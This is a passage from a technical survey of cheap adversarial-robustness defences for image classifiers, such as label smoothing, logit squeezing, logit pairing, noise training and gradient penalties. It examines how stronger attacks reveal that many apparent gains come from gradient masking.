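Ordinary training gives the network a target of 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. Label smoothing takes a share $\gamma$ of that target and spreads it evenly over all $C$ classes:

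$$\tilde y = (1-\gamma)\,y + \gamma u$$

Here $y$ is the original target vector and $u$ is the uniform distribution, with $1/C$ in every entry. With ten classes and $\gamma = 0.1$, the target is 0.91 for the true class and 0.01 for each of the others. Cross-entropy is lowest when the output matches the target, so giving the true class a probability above 0.91 increases the loss.

Entropy maximisation keeps the original target and subtracts the prediction entropy from the loss:

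$$L = -\log p_y - \lambda H(p)$$

Both penalties pull the output towards the uniform distribution. Jin, Fan and colleagues (2020) show this in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Deep Learning* by rewriting the penalties using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D(q\,\|\,p) = \sum_i q_i \log(q_i/p_i)$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and its value usually changes when $q$ and $p$ are swapped.

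$$L_{\text{smooth}} = -(1-\gamma)\log p_y + \gamma\, D(u\,\|\,p) + \gamma \log C$$

$$L_{\text{entropy}} = -\log p_y + \lambda\, D(p\,\|\,u) - \lambda \log C$$

The first identity holds because smoothing adds $\gamma$ times the average of $-\log p_i$, and that average equals $D(u\,\|\,p) + \log C$. The second holds because $D(p\,\|\,u) = \log C - H(p)$. The $\log C$ terms are constant, so they don't affect training. *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions* (2017) had already noted that the two penalties differ in the direction of the divergence, and *Generalized Entropy Regularization* (2020) derives the entropy version as a limiting case of a wider family.

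The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the classifier is very confident. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, $D(u\,\|\,p)$ is 0.31 and $D(p\,\|\,u)$ is 0.27. For logits of 20, 10 and 0, they are 8.90 and 1.10. Label smoothing's term grows without limit as any class's probability approaches zero, whereas the entropy term can't exceed $\log C$, so its gradient shrinks once the logits are large.

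*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) gives the usual strengths as 0.01 to 0.1 for $\gamma$ and about 0.1 for $\lambda$. Jin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 2 and, on ten-class datasets, $\gamma$ to 0.74, so that the same output minimises both losses. In that output, the true class has a probability of only about 0.33 and each of the other nine has 0.074.

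### Why lower confidence might help

Smoothing puts a ceiling on the logit gap. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, write the loss in terms of the gaps and set its derivative to zero. If all the wrong classes have equal logits, the best gap is

$$m = \log\!\left(\frac{C}{\gamma} - C + 1\right)$$

With ten classes, this is 4.5 for $\gamma = 0.1$ and 0.75 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The measured logits fit this well. They ranged from about −5 to 15 without smoothing, from −0.55 to 4.5 at $\gamma = 0.1$, and from −0.08 to 0.7 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

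A smaller logit gap on its own would bring the decision boundary closer to the input, so the defence works only if the input gradients shrink more than the gap does. Goibert and Dohmatob argue that they do. They generalise smoothing by letting the share $\alpha$ taken from the true class go to any distribution $q'$, and prove that this adds the term $\alpha\,(y - q')^\top z$ to the ordinary loss. Their four variants spread the share evenly over the wrong classes, give it all to the least likely class, use a softened version of that rule, or give it all to the runner-up. The runner-up variant penalises the logit gap, which Cubuk and colleagues were trying to widen.

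Their argument for robustness is that an FGSM-like attack needs a budget of at least $1/\|\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_k\|_1$, so a smaller gradient difference makes the attack harder. But the numerator should be the logit gap, not 1. With a numerator of 1, dividing every logit by ten would look like a tenfold gain in robustness, although it leaves the decision boundaries unchanged. The gradients they plot as evidence come from one-layer linear classifiers on MNIST.

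They also have a better argument, based on a two-class problem with Gaussian features. The attacker can shift each feature by $\epsilon$, so the most robust linear classifier ignores any feature whose mean is less than $\epsilon$ from zero. In their example, the classifier with the best clean accuracy weights all features equally. Label smoothing shifted weight towards the features with the strongest signal, which raised accuracy under attack and barely changed clean accuracy. Masking can't explain this gain, because the worst attack on a linear classifier has an exact formula. Experiments are needed to tell whether a deep network gains in the same way.

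Either penalty is attractive in practice because it changes one line of the loss and adds almost no computation. In the CIFAR-10 tests by Jin and colleagues, clean accuracy was 94.78% with ordinary training, 94.71% with entropy maximisation, 95.15% with label smoothing and 86.47% with adversarial training.

### Ten attack steps or forty

Jin and colleagues attacked these ResNet-18 networks with PGD, restarting it five times from points close to the image. They made the black-box examples for the first three networks using an ordinary network, and those for the last using an adversarially trained one.

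| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | Entropy maximisation | Label smoothing | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | under 0.1% | 37.49% | 46.12% | 48.87% |
| PGD, 20 steps, 8/255 | under 0.1% | 14.59% | 23.11% | 44.61% |
| PGD, 40 steps, 8/255 | under 0.1% | 5.01% | 6.26% | 43.03% |
| Black-box PGD, 10 steps, 8/255 | 7.57% | 13.26% | 10.20% | 63.90% |
| PGD, 10 steps, 4/255 | 3.27% | 58.45% | 66.07% | 68.33% |
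| PGD, 40 steps, 4/255 | under 0.1% | 21.12% | 24.60% | 67.51% |

Against a ten-step attack with a perturbation budget of 8/255, label smoothing looks nearly as good as adversarial training. With forty steps, label smoothing and entropy maximisation both leave the network less accurate than random guessing, while adversarial training loses only six points of accuracy. The ten-step attack was very weak because each step moved a pixel by a tenth of the budget, so the attack could reach the edge of the allowed region only if every step went in the same direction.

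The black-box row shows that the ten-step result was due to gradient masking, because an attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it. Adversarial examples made on the ordinary network cut the smoothed network's accuracy to 10.20%, while the attack using the smoothed network's own gradients left it at 46.12%. Those gradients led away from the adversarial examples. With adversarial training, the white-box attack did more damage, as it normally should. The examples made on the ordinary network also fooled the defended networks almost as often as the ordinary one, so the penalties had hardly moved the decision boundaries at this budget.

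Random search gave more direct evidence. Of 1,000 test images, 487 survived PGD on the label-smoothed network, but random search with 10,000 perturbations per image found adversarial examples for 70 of them. It also found them for 20 of the 368 images that survived PGD on the entropy-maximisation network, but for none of the 493 that survived on the adversarially trained network.

Some robustness may remain at 4/255. On CIFAR-10, networks trained with the penalties kept 21% to 25% accuracy after forty attack steps, while the ordinary network had almost none. On SVHN at the same budget, entropy maximisation scored 40.85% and label smoothing 44.53%, against 8.37% for ordinary training and 77.71% for adversarial training. Jin and colleagues conclude that the penalties improve robustness to small perturbations. However, the CIFAR-10 figures are upper bounds, because the attack had not converged.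 Accuracy with entropy maximisation fell from 58.45% to 36.73% to 21.12% as the steps doubled from 10 to 20 to 40, and a longer attack would probably have lowered it further. On CIFAR-100, the gain at 4/255 shrank to just over one percentage point by forty steps. On MNIST, with a budget of 32/255, entropy maximisation scored 19.89% and ordinary training 19.04%.

### Small gradients on a bent surface

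The penalties shrink the gradients. On 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, Jin and colleagues measured the logit gap and the steepest rate at which the logits change with the input. Entropy maximisation cut the average gap from 10.55 to 1.31 and the average rate from 72.26 to 3.44. The ratio of gap to rate, averaged over the images, rose from 0.19 to 2.81, compared with 0.64 for an adversarially trained network.

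Under a 20-step attack with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.5, entropy maximisation kept 16.6% accuracy and adversarial training kept 59.1%. The ratio is therefore not a reliable guide to distance, since it would have put entropy maximisation well ahead.

The ratio fails because the gradient describes the surface only very close to the image, and the penalty flattened the surface there but left it steep a short distance away. Jin and colleagues compared the actual change in the logits between an image and its adversarial version with the change that the gradient predicts. The error was between four and five times the predicted change on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, and 52 times with entropy maximisation. The correlation between the ratio and the perturbation that an attack needed fell from 0.83 to 0.48. When they plotted the loss around the first eight test images, about two of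 them sat in a small pit where an iterative attack could get stuck.

### What restores the attack

Fu and colleagues found an even greater illusion of robustness with heavier smoothing. They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at a range of smoothing factors. Resistance to PGD appeared above a factor of 0.3 and peaked at 0.9, where the target assigns 0.19 to the true class and 0.09 to every other class. The table compares that network with an adversarially trained one at a budget of 8/255.

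| Attack | Adversarial training | Label smoothing, 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.83% | 94.74% |
| FGSM | 56.88% | 67.17% |
| PGD, 10 steps of $\epsilon/5$ | 52.32% | 64.01% |
| PGD, 20 steps of $\epsilon/10$ | 51.24% | 74.83% |
| PGD, 40 steps of $\epsilon/20$ | 51.14% | 73.15% |
| PGD on the logit gap, 20 steps | 50.73% | 74.10% |
| MultiTargeted | 50.34% | 25.02% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 49.35% | 6.86% |
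| Output diversified initialisation | 49.13% | 0.15% |
| PGD examples from an ordinary network | 85.15% | 8.15% |

MultiTargeted restarts PGD 18 times and varies the wrong class it targets between restarts. Output diversified initialisation restarts PGD 20 times from points chosen to make the logits vary as much as possible.

Forty attack steps had little effect here, although they had broken the defence in tests by Jin and colleagues. One likely reason is that Fu and colleagues made the steps smaller as they added more, so the steps could add up to at most twice the perturbation budget. Jin and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so their forty steps could add up to four times the budget, and they also used restarts.

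Changing the loss didn't help the attack either. PGD on the logit gap left 74.10% accuracy, so the vanishing gradients of over-confident networks don't explain the attack's failure. Fu and colleagues rank new starting points as the most effective remedy, followed by larger steps and then new losses. The ranking is rough, since the attacks differ in several ways at once, but other tests support the first two remedies. The original C&W attack, with an $\ell_2$ budget of 140/255, left 37.83% accuracy when it started from the image and 8.49% when it started from a black square. The same change moved an adversarially trained network's accuracy by only one point. Fu and colleagues' own attack did more damage to the smoothed network with larger steps.

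They admit that their explanation is incomplete. In a one-dimensional sketch, smoothing compresses the logits and moves the points where two classes tie further apart, so an attacker who uses the gradient to lower the true class's logit may not reach a tie within the budget. But adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary network succeeded on more than 90% of images, and they should have failed if the boundaries had moved that far. Ma, Huang and Bailey (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, instead attribute the effect to a dominant term in the attacker's loss, a problem they found in 6 of 17 defences. Fu and colleagues object that it is not clear how smoothing would cause the imbalance.

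Label smoothing stops an attacker who runs PGD with default settings, but fails against one who runs the same attack on any ordinary network and reuses the resulting adversarial examples. Fu and colleagues are therefore too generous in still recommending it where a developer needs a low level of defence quickly.

### The favourable results of 2019

Goibert and Dohmatob reported that all four of their label-smoothing variants improved robustness on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, and often matched or beat adversarial training. They tested against FGSM, BIM, C&W and DeepFool, an attack that repeatedly steps towards the nearest decision boundary predicted by a linear approximation. They ran no black-box test. BIM starts from the original image, where the gradient was least informative in the later experiments.

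The C&W results are weaker than they look. According to a footnote, the attack ran for too few iterations on the CIFAR-10 ResNet and the SVHN network, and more "would have broken the models". The comparison with adversarial training is also lenient, because that baseline used only three PGD steps and was left out for the CIFAR-10 ResNet, where it took too long to train. The deep-network results are all consistent with masking. Shafahi and colleagues tested a different defence, in which they added Gaussian noise to the training images.

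### Confidence, calibration and robustness

A classifier is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right on 80% of the inputs where it reports 80% confidence. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, showed that both underconfidence and overconfidence can weaken an attack. They divided the logits of a two-class text classifier by a large number, which lowered its confidence to 50.00007% without changing any predicted labels. Accuracy under an attack that alters individual characters rose from 20.11% to 32.18%. Making the same classifier extremely confident raised it to 65.60%. When the attacker rescaled the logits before searching for adversarial examples, accuracy fell back to about 21% or 22% in both cases.

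Penalising high confidence and penalising low confidence can therefore both appear to work. However, rescaling the logits is not enough to undo label smoothing on images, because it doesn't change the direction of the logit-gap gradient, and PGD also failed when it used that gradient.

Raina and colleagues did find one gain that remained after rescaling. Training at a temperature of 200 raised accuracy under the character attack from 21.11% to 35.18% and lowered clean accuracy by one point. However, high-temperature training pushes the logits apart, so this gain is not evidence for smoothing. It also conflicts with the image results of Xuan and colleagues, whose high-temperature networks failed against targeted attacks.

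Mild smoothing may help in other settings. *DeepTrust* (2025) applies it to Android malware detectors, moving the labels towards a random forest's predictions instead of the uniform distribution. Smoothing factors of 0.1 and 0.2 improved detection of malware whose features an attacker had altered, but high factors made it worse. On CIFAR-10, only heavy smoothing appeared to help. The two results are hard to compare because the random forest supplies information about each app that a uniform target does not.

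In *LiST*, Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) explain that calibration alone can't make a network robust, because rescaling the logits doesn't change the guaranteed distance to the decision boundary. Their method therefore constrains $L$, the Lipschitz constant that limits how fast the logits can change with the input, during training. After each epoch, it finds the temperature that would best calibrate the network and divides $L$ by it. This tightens the limit when the network is over-confident and relaxes it when under-confident.

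They also point out that a very low $L$ forces a network to make low-confidence predictions, because its output can't change from one confident answer to another between nearby inputs. This offers another explanation for the small logit gaps of adversarially trained networks. Their low confidence may be a side effect of smoothness, in which case training directly for low confidence need not make a network smooth.

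## Penalising large logits and pairing logits

Label smoothing lowers a classifier's confidence by changing its training targets. Another option is to keep the targets and penalise the logits directly. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow, 2018) proposed three such penalties. Two of them, logit squeezing and clean logit pairing, need no adversarial examples and add almost no computation. The third, adversarial logit pairing, requires adversarial examples and briefly appeared to be the best defence available for ImageNet.

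### The three penalties

Logit squeezing penalises the size of the logits. With a squared norm, the loss is

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\|z(x)\|_2^2$$

Clean logit pairing splits each training batch into random pairs of unaltered images, $x$ and $x'$, and penalises the distance between their logits:

$$L(\theta, x, y) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(x')\|_2^2$$

The two images usually belong to different classes, so this penalty works against the classifier's main task. Kannan and colleagues included it only as a control, to see what pairing does without adversarial examples, and were surprised that it seemed to work. Averaged over random pairs, the squared distance is twice the variance of the logits across the training set. Clean pairing therefore pulls every image's logits towards their common average, while squeezing pulls them towards zero. Kannan and colleagues suspected that clean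 pairing helped by making the logits smaller, so they tried squeezing, which did slightly better on MNIST.

Adversarial logit pairing matches each image with its own adversarial version $\tilde x$:

$$J(\theta) + \lambda\,\|z(x) - z(\tilde x)\|_2^2$$

Here $J$ is the adversarial training loss, which Kannan and colleagues computed on batches of half clean and half adversarial images. They argued that ordinary adversarial training teaches the network that a perturbed image of a cat still shows a cat, but not that it is nearly identical to the particular image it was made from. The pairing term adds that information. It doesn't reduce computation, because training still has to generate the adversarial images.

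Without a penalty, cross-entropy always rewards larger logits on a correctly classified training image. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2020), in *Constraining Logits by Bounded Function for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that squeezing makes the best logits finite. For a network flexible enough to choose its logits freely on each image, they are

$$z_y = \frac{1 - p_y}{\lambda}, \qquad z_k = -\frac{p_k}{\lambda} \;\; (k \neq y)$$

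With ten classes and $\lambda = 0.5$, solving these equations gives a logit gap of about 1.5 and a true-class probability of about 0.33. Label smoothing with $\gamma = 0.74$, the heavy setting that Jin and colleagues tested, trains the model towards almost the same output.

Small logits are not enough to make a network robust. Kanai and colleagues capped the logits with a tanh function, but the values entering the function could still grow. When those values were large, the networks were still vulnerable despite their small logits. As with label smoothing, logit squeezing can help only if the network also becomes less sensitive to its input.

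### The first results

Kannan and colleagues reported that on MNIST, with the usual budget of 0.3, squeezing kept 86.4% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack, compared with 93.2% for adversarial training. Against examples made on another network, squeezing did slightly better than adversarial training, with 96.8% accuracy compared with 96.0%. On SVHN, clean pairing scored 39.1% under white-box attack and adversarial training scored 44.4%. Kannan and colleagues used both penalties with Gaussian noise added to the training images, and on MNIST the noise alone raised accuracy under PGD from nearly zero to about 25%.

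Kannan and colleagues made their main claim about ImageNet, where nobody had yet got multi-step adversarial training to work. They trained on 53 GPUs for about six days, then measured accuracy under the most damaging of several targeted attacks, with perturbations of up to 16/255 and at most ten steps. Their adversarially trained network scored 3.9%, and adding adversarial logit pairing raised this to 27.9%. The best earlier defence they tested scored 1.5%.

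They used targeted attacks because an untargeted one can succeed by making the model confuse two similar dog breeds, which they considered a trivial mistake. Targeted attacks are easier to defend against, since the attacker must reach one particular class out of a thousand. Ten steps is also very few for such a difficult search.

### A longer attack on ImageNet

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked a residual network from the official code release. Raising the number of PGD steps from the default of 20 to 100 lowered its accuracy significantly. With up to 1,000 steps, a targeted attack with a perturbation bound of 16/255 reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the attacker's chosen label on 98.6% of images. An untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

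Engstrom and colleagues also plotted the loss around test images. Adversarial pairing sometimes lowered the loss close to the image and made the surrounding surface bumpier than an ordinary network's. PGD needed more steps to fool the paired network, but at this budget it still reduced both networks to about 0% accuracy.

They also criticised two aspects of the training objective. Ordinary adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst images the attacker can find, whereas the version they analysed applied cross-entropy to clean images and used adversarial images only in the pairing term. Kannan and colleagues also trained on targeted attacks, which push an image towards one chosen class and so may not find the perturbation that raises the loss most.

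In private correspondence, Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for the released model but said that their published figures came from other, unreleased models. The 0.6% is therefore not a direct test of the 27.9% claim. However, the existence of other models does little to support that claim, because the only evidence for it came from attacks with ten steps or fewer.

### Larger steps and many restarts

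Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) tested all three penalties in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained their own squeezed and clean-paired networks, with Gaussian noise, because Kannan and colleagues had released none. They then attacked with PGD, searching for the most damaging combination of step size and number of steps and restarting many times from random points.

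In the table below, the "default" attack is a single run of 40 steps on MNIST or 10 steps on CIFAR-10. The "strong" attack uses 200 much larger steps with 10,000 restarts on MNIST, and 400 steps of twice the default size with 100 restarts on CIFAR-10. The perturbation budget is 0.3 on MNIST and 16/255 on CIFAR-10, which is twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10. "Mixed" adversarial training uses half clean and half adversarial images.

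| Training | MNIST, default | MNIST, strong | CIFAR-10, default | CIFAR-10, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 5.0% | 27.0% | 1.7% |
| Clean pairing | 62.4% | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.0% |
| Clean cross-entropy with adversarial pairing | 96.0% | 88.9% | 23.6% | 10.7% |
| Mixed adversarial training | 95.6% | 88.2% | 18.6% | 7.3% |
| Mixed, with adversarial pairing | 97.2% | 89.9% | 21.8% | 10.5% |
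| Fully adversarial training | 95.2% | 88.0% | 16.0% | 6.7% |
| Fully adversarial, with adversarial pairing | 96.6% | 85.7% | 19.0% | 6.4% |

Logit squeezing and clean logit pairing lost almost all their apparent robustness under stronger PGD attacks. On MNIST, using more and larger steps in a single run cut the squeezed network's accuracy from 70.6% to 39.0%, and restarts caused the rest of the drop. Plots of the loss around MNIST images show many local maxima where PGD can get stuck. For some images, PGD reached a loss high enough to guarantee a mistake only from a good starting point.

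SPSA, which estimates the gradient from the network's outputs, left the squeezed MNIST network with 54.1% accuracy, so a tester who relied on it to check for gradient masking would have been badly misled. Square Attack, which uses random search, was much more effective. Andriushchenko and colleagues ran it once on the same networks, with at most 20,000 queries per image. Accuracy fell to 2.6% for squeezing and 6.1% for clean pairing on MNIST, and to 7.2% and 0.2% on CIFAR-10. On the squeezed MNIST network, Square Attack lowered accuracy more than the strong PGD attack, which could take up to two million gradient steps per image.

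Kanai and colleagues later argued that squeezing does more than hide gradients. Under the Square attack at the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255, a squeezed ResNet-18 kept 20.1% accuracy and a larger squeezed network kept 30.2%, compared with 0.3% and 0.2% without squeezing. Square uses random search rather than gradients, so some of this gain may be real. But Kanai and colleagues allowed only 5,000 queries, a quarter of the number Andriushchenko and colleagues used, and they chose the strength of the penalty separately for each attack. Adding squeezing to adversarial training on CIFAR-10 raised accuracy under SPSA and Square by less than one percentage point.

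### What remains of adversarial pairing

Adversarial pairing was more robust, which is unsurprising for a method that trains on adversarial examples. Under the strong attack, adding it to mixed adversarial training gained 1.7 points on MNIST and 3.2 on CIFAR-10, but adding it to fully adversarial training lost 2.3 and 0.3 points respectively. These results come from 1,000 test images, so the smallest differences mean little.

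Mosbach and colleagues also tested Tiny ImageNet, a smaller dataset with 200 classes. The accuracy of a released model that Kannan and colleagues had fine-tuned on it fell from 31.8% under a ten-step attack to 3.6% under the strong targeted attack. For networks trained from scratch on mixed batches, pairing raised accuracy from 9.4% to 13.5%. Changing the training attack from targeted to untargeted, without pairing, raised it from 9.4% to 17.9%. This suggests that the 3.9% baseline on ImageNet was low partly because Kannan and colleagues trained on targeted attacks. With fully adversarial batches, however, the same change lowered accuracy from 16.3% to 12.5%.

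Mosbach and colleagues could not tell whether the remaining gains from pairing were real or came from a distorted loss surface. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, offered an explanation of where they come from. Expanding the pairing penalty gives

$$\|z(x) - z(\tilde x)\|^2 = \|z(x)\|^2 + \|z(\tilde x)\|^2 - 2\,z(x)^\top z(\tilde x)$$

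The first two terms apply logit squeezing to the clean image and the adversarial one. Only the last term rewards agreement between the two images' logits. A network can therefore lower the penalty without making its predictions more consistent. For example, halving every logit cuts the penalty to a quarter but doesn't change any predicted label.

Their CIFAR-10 experiments support this reading. Adversarial pairing cut the variance of the logits on clean images from 8.31 to 4.02. Adding plain squeezing to adversarial training recovered slightly more than half the improvement that pairing gave under a ten-step attack. Adding squeezing to a network that already used pairing made it worse, probably because the two together were too strong.

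Summers and Dinneen then separated the two effects. They encouraged agreement by using cross-entropy between the two sets of predicted probabilities, and gave squeezing its own weight. Their full method also included mild label smoothing and a form of mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels. The table compares this method with the alternatives at a perturbation budget of 0.03, just under 8/255.

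| Attack on CIFAR-10 | Adversarial training | With adversarial pairing | Full combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.8% | 74.0% | 68.5% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.3% | 48.5% | 51.0% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | 45.2% | 48.3% | 51.1% |
| SPSA, on 1,000 images | 45.4% | 46.1% | 47.9% |

Running PGD for longer made almost no difference to any of the three, but SPSA shrank the advantage of pairing from about three points to 0.7, or seven images in the sample. Summers and Dinneen concluded that pairing and their own combination probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps don't reveal, though they still considered part of the gain real. The full combination also lost seven points of clean accuracy.

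A later paper, *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification* (2025), reports a similar trade-off, in which adversarial pairing raises robustness but clearly lowers clean accuracy. It attributes this to forcing the logits of clean and adversarial images to match exactly, and proposes matching their relative sizes instead.

### Adding Gaussian noise

After these attacks, Shafahi and colleagues made the strongest claims for low-computation logit penalties. They combined very strong logit squeezing or label smoothing with Gaussian noise on the training images. Their best-known CIFAR-10 network used squeezing and noise with a standard deviation of 20 on the 0–255 scale. Its accuracy was 52.55% under 20-step PGD at 8/255 and 92.68% on clean images, compared with 45.84% and 87.25% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. It needed about a quarter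 of the training computation, according to Shafahi and colleagues' count of forward and backward passes.

The noise was essential. On MNIST, networks trained with smoothing or squeezing alone had 0% accuracy under 40-step PGD, and networks trained with noise alone had about 11%. Squeezing and noise together reached 79.13%, and the best combination of smoothing and noise reached 83.60% after much longer training. Adversarial training did better, with 93.20%.

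Shafahi and colleagues used the ratio of logit gap to gradient difference to investigate why the combination works. On MNIST, noise alone mainly widened the gap. Label smoothing alone shrank the gradients, but it shrank the gap so much that robustness fell slightly. Using both made the gradients much smaller and better aligned. Logit squeezing with noise also shrank the gradients while widening the gap.

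They suggest that a penalty on clean images controls the network only at those images, while noise extends its effect to their surroundings. A short calculation shows how this can happen. If the logits were linear in the pixels, with $\nabla_x z$ the matrix of their gradients, then averaging the squeezing penalty over noise $\eta$ of standard deviation $\sigma$ would give

$$\mathbb{E}_\eta\,\|z(x + \eta)\|_2^2 = \|z(x)\|_2^2 + \sigma^2\,\|\nabla_x z\|_F^2$$

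where the last norm is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Squeezing noisy images therefore also penalises the logit gradients, even though training never computes them. Neither ingredient has this explicit term on its own. For a real network the equation is only a rough guide, because the noise is large enough for the gradients to change.

Noise is also a poor substitute for an attack because its direction is random, even though its standard deviation of 20 exceeds the attack budget of 8. If we again assume linear logits, and every pixel's gradient has the same size, noise of this strength typically changes the logit gap less than 5% as much as an FGSM step of 8/255. Training therefore rarely exposes the network to anything like a worst-case perturbation.

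### How much of the gain survives

Shafahi and colleagues ran stronger attacks on a related CIFAR-10 network, trained with squeezing and noise of standard deviation 30. Under 20-step PGD it scored 52.30% when the attack used cross-entropy and 49.73% when it used a loss on the logits. The second attack lowered its accuracy further as the number of steps grew:

| PGD steps, loss on the logits | Accuracy |
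|---|---|
| 20 | 49.73% |
| 40 | 45.33% |
| 100 | 42.36% |
| 400 | 41.58% |
| 1,000 | 40.94% |

The adversarially trained network scored 46.90% under 20 steps of PGD on the same kind of loss. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that the squeezed network is the less robust of the two under very long attacks, but stress that it has higher clean accuracy and trains faster.

Accuracy levels off near 41%, far higher than with label smoothing without noise. Summers and Dinneen's label-smoothed CIFAR-10 network fell from 34.4% accuracy at 20 steps to 7.2% at 1,000. Shafahi and colleagues found other encouraging signs. Nine restarts of the 20-step attack lowered accuracy only to 49.86%, and the loss surface around eight test images looked smooth. Examples made on another network did less damage than white-box attacks, as expected.

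None of these checks rules out masking, and the MNIST results are a strong reason to suspect it. One of Shafahi and colleagues' networks, trained with a squeezing weight of 0.5 and noise of standard deviation 0.5, scored 72.44% under 40-step PGD. Mosbach and colleagues' squeezed network used the same two values and scored 70.6% under a similar attack, but only 5.0% under one with larger steps and 10,000 restarts. The penalties may differ slightly in form, but there is little reason to expect the first network to stay accurate under the stronger attack.

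On CIFAR-10 the comparison is less clear. Mosbach and colleagues also trained with noise, of about 15/255, and their squeezed network fell to 1.7%. But they used a smaller network and a budget of 16/255, and Shafahi and colleagues used much stronger logit squeezing. Shafahi and colleagues never combined long attacks with many restarts or ran a query-based attack such as Square, so their 40.94% is still a loose upper bound. Some of their label-smoothed networks look more doubtful. One scored 53.93% under PGD on cross-entropy but only 40.68% when the attack used the logits, which suggests that much of its advantage came from a misleading loss.

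Shafahi and colleagues also reported that a squeezed network kept 26.00% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under 200 PGD steps, while an adversarially trained one kept 16.50%. However, the adversarially trained network was a weak baseline because its training used only two attack steps per batch. The evaluation attack also used only cross-entropy.

### A recent revival

Zhang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Uncertainty Principle*, returned to the idea of robustness without adversarial training. They start from a network trained on clean images and fine-tune it with a masking method. For images that the network gets wrong or classifies with little confidence, the method finds the pixels where the product of pixel value and input gradient is largest, and blends them with random noise. A second version adds a penalty on the variance of each image's logits:

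$$\frac{1}{C}\sum_{j=1}^{C}\big(z_j - \bar z\big)^2$$

where $\bar z$ is the average of the $C$ logits. This is logit squeezing with the average removed first, so adding the same constant to every logit has no effect. The second version also includes a smaller term that compares the network's predictions on two altered versions of the image.

The next table gives their CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at 8/255. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training.

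| Attack | TRADES | Masking | Masking and logit penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.57% | 85.27% | 87.64% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 44.14% | 77.55% | 62.71% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 43.92% | 77.02% | 36.92% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR | 42.27% | 1.28% | 43.29% |

With masking alone, almost any attack on the logits can break the network. Adding the logit penalty fixes that weakness but halves accuracy under Auto-PGD on cross-entropy. Zhang and colleagues describe the result as more balanced and note that training takes about a third as long as TRADES. They also point out that the finished network contains no mechanism for obfuscating gradients, but trained weights can mask gradients without one. Accuracy is 26 points lower under Auto-PGD than under PGD, although both attack the same loss, so PGD missed many adversarial examples.

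Against an attacker who runs both versions of Auto-PGD, accuracy is at most 36.92% and could be much lower. Zhang and colleagues did not run the full AutoAttack ensemble, and they present the method as a test of their theory rather than a finished defence. On a small vision transformer, the same combination scored 14.59% under Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss, compared with 32.46% for TRADES.

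## Penalising the input gradient

Penalties on confidence or logit size change a classifier's outputs but can leave it just as sensitive to its input. Penalising the input gradient targets that sensitivity directly. It also has a better theoretical basis, because adversarial training reduces to this penalty when the perturbation budget is very small.

### The dual norm

A small perturbation $\delta$ changes the loss by about $\delta^\top \nabla_x L$. The largest value this product can take within the budget gives an estimate of the worst-case loss:

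$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_*$$

The last term contains the dual norm of the gradient, which depends on the norm used to measure $\delta$. An $\ell_p$ budget gives an $\ell_q$ gradient norm, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$. As with the logit gap, an $\ell_\infty$ budget therefore gives the $\ell_1$ norm, and an $\ell_2$ budget gives the $\ell_2$ norm.

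*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) links two older defences, adversarial training and gradient penalties. Averaging the clean loss with the loss on an attacked copy gives, to first order, $L + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x L\|_*$. The original FGSM training is therefore roughly equivalent to adding an $\ell_1$ gradient penalty. Training on attacked images alone doubles the penalty's weight to $\epsilon$.

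The approximation gets worse as the budget grows, even if the logits are exactly linear, because cross-entropy is curved. In the earlier two-class example, with a logit gap of 2 and a gradient difference of 40, the loss is 0.127 and the $\ell_1$ norm of its gradient is 4.77. At a budget of 1/255, the approximation gives a loss increase of 0.019, and the true increase is 0.020. At 8/255, it gives 0.15, and the true increase is 0.26.

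Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained small CIFAR-10 networks with $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ gradient penalties, one-step adversarial training and seven-step PGD training, varying the strength of each. All of these methods gave almost the same trade-off between clean accuracy and vulnerability. The choice of norm hardly mattered, because the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ norms of the gradient rose and fell together. But the test attack could change each pixel by only 0.5% of its range, about 1.3/255, which is small enough that a first-order formula should work well.

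### Double backpropagation and finite differences

Drucker and Le Cun introduced the gradient penalty in 1991 to improve accuracy on clean data. *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (Lyu, 2015) proposed a family of such penalties as a defence.

Training with the penalty requires the derivative of a derivative. The usual method, double backpropagation, has three steps:

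1. A forward pass computes the loss.
2. A backward pass computes the input gradient $\nabla_x L$, and the software records every operation in that pass.
3. A second backward pass runs through all the recorded operations to find how each weight affects both the loss and the size of the input gradient.

For a squared $\ell_2$ penalty, the third step computes

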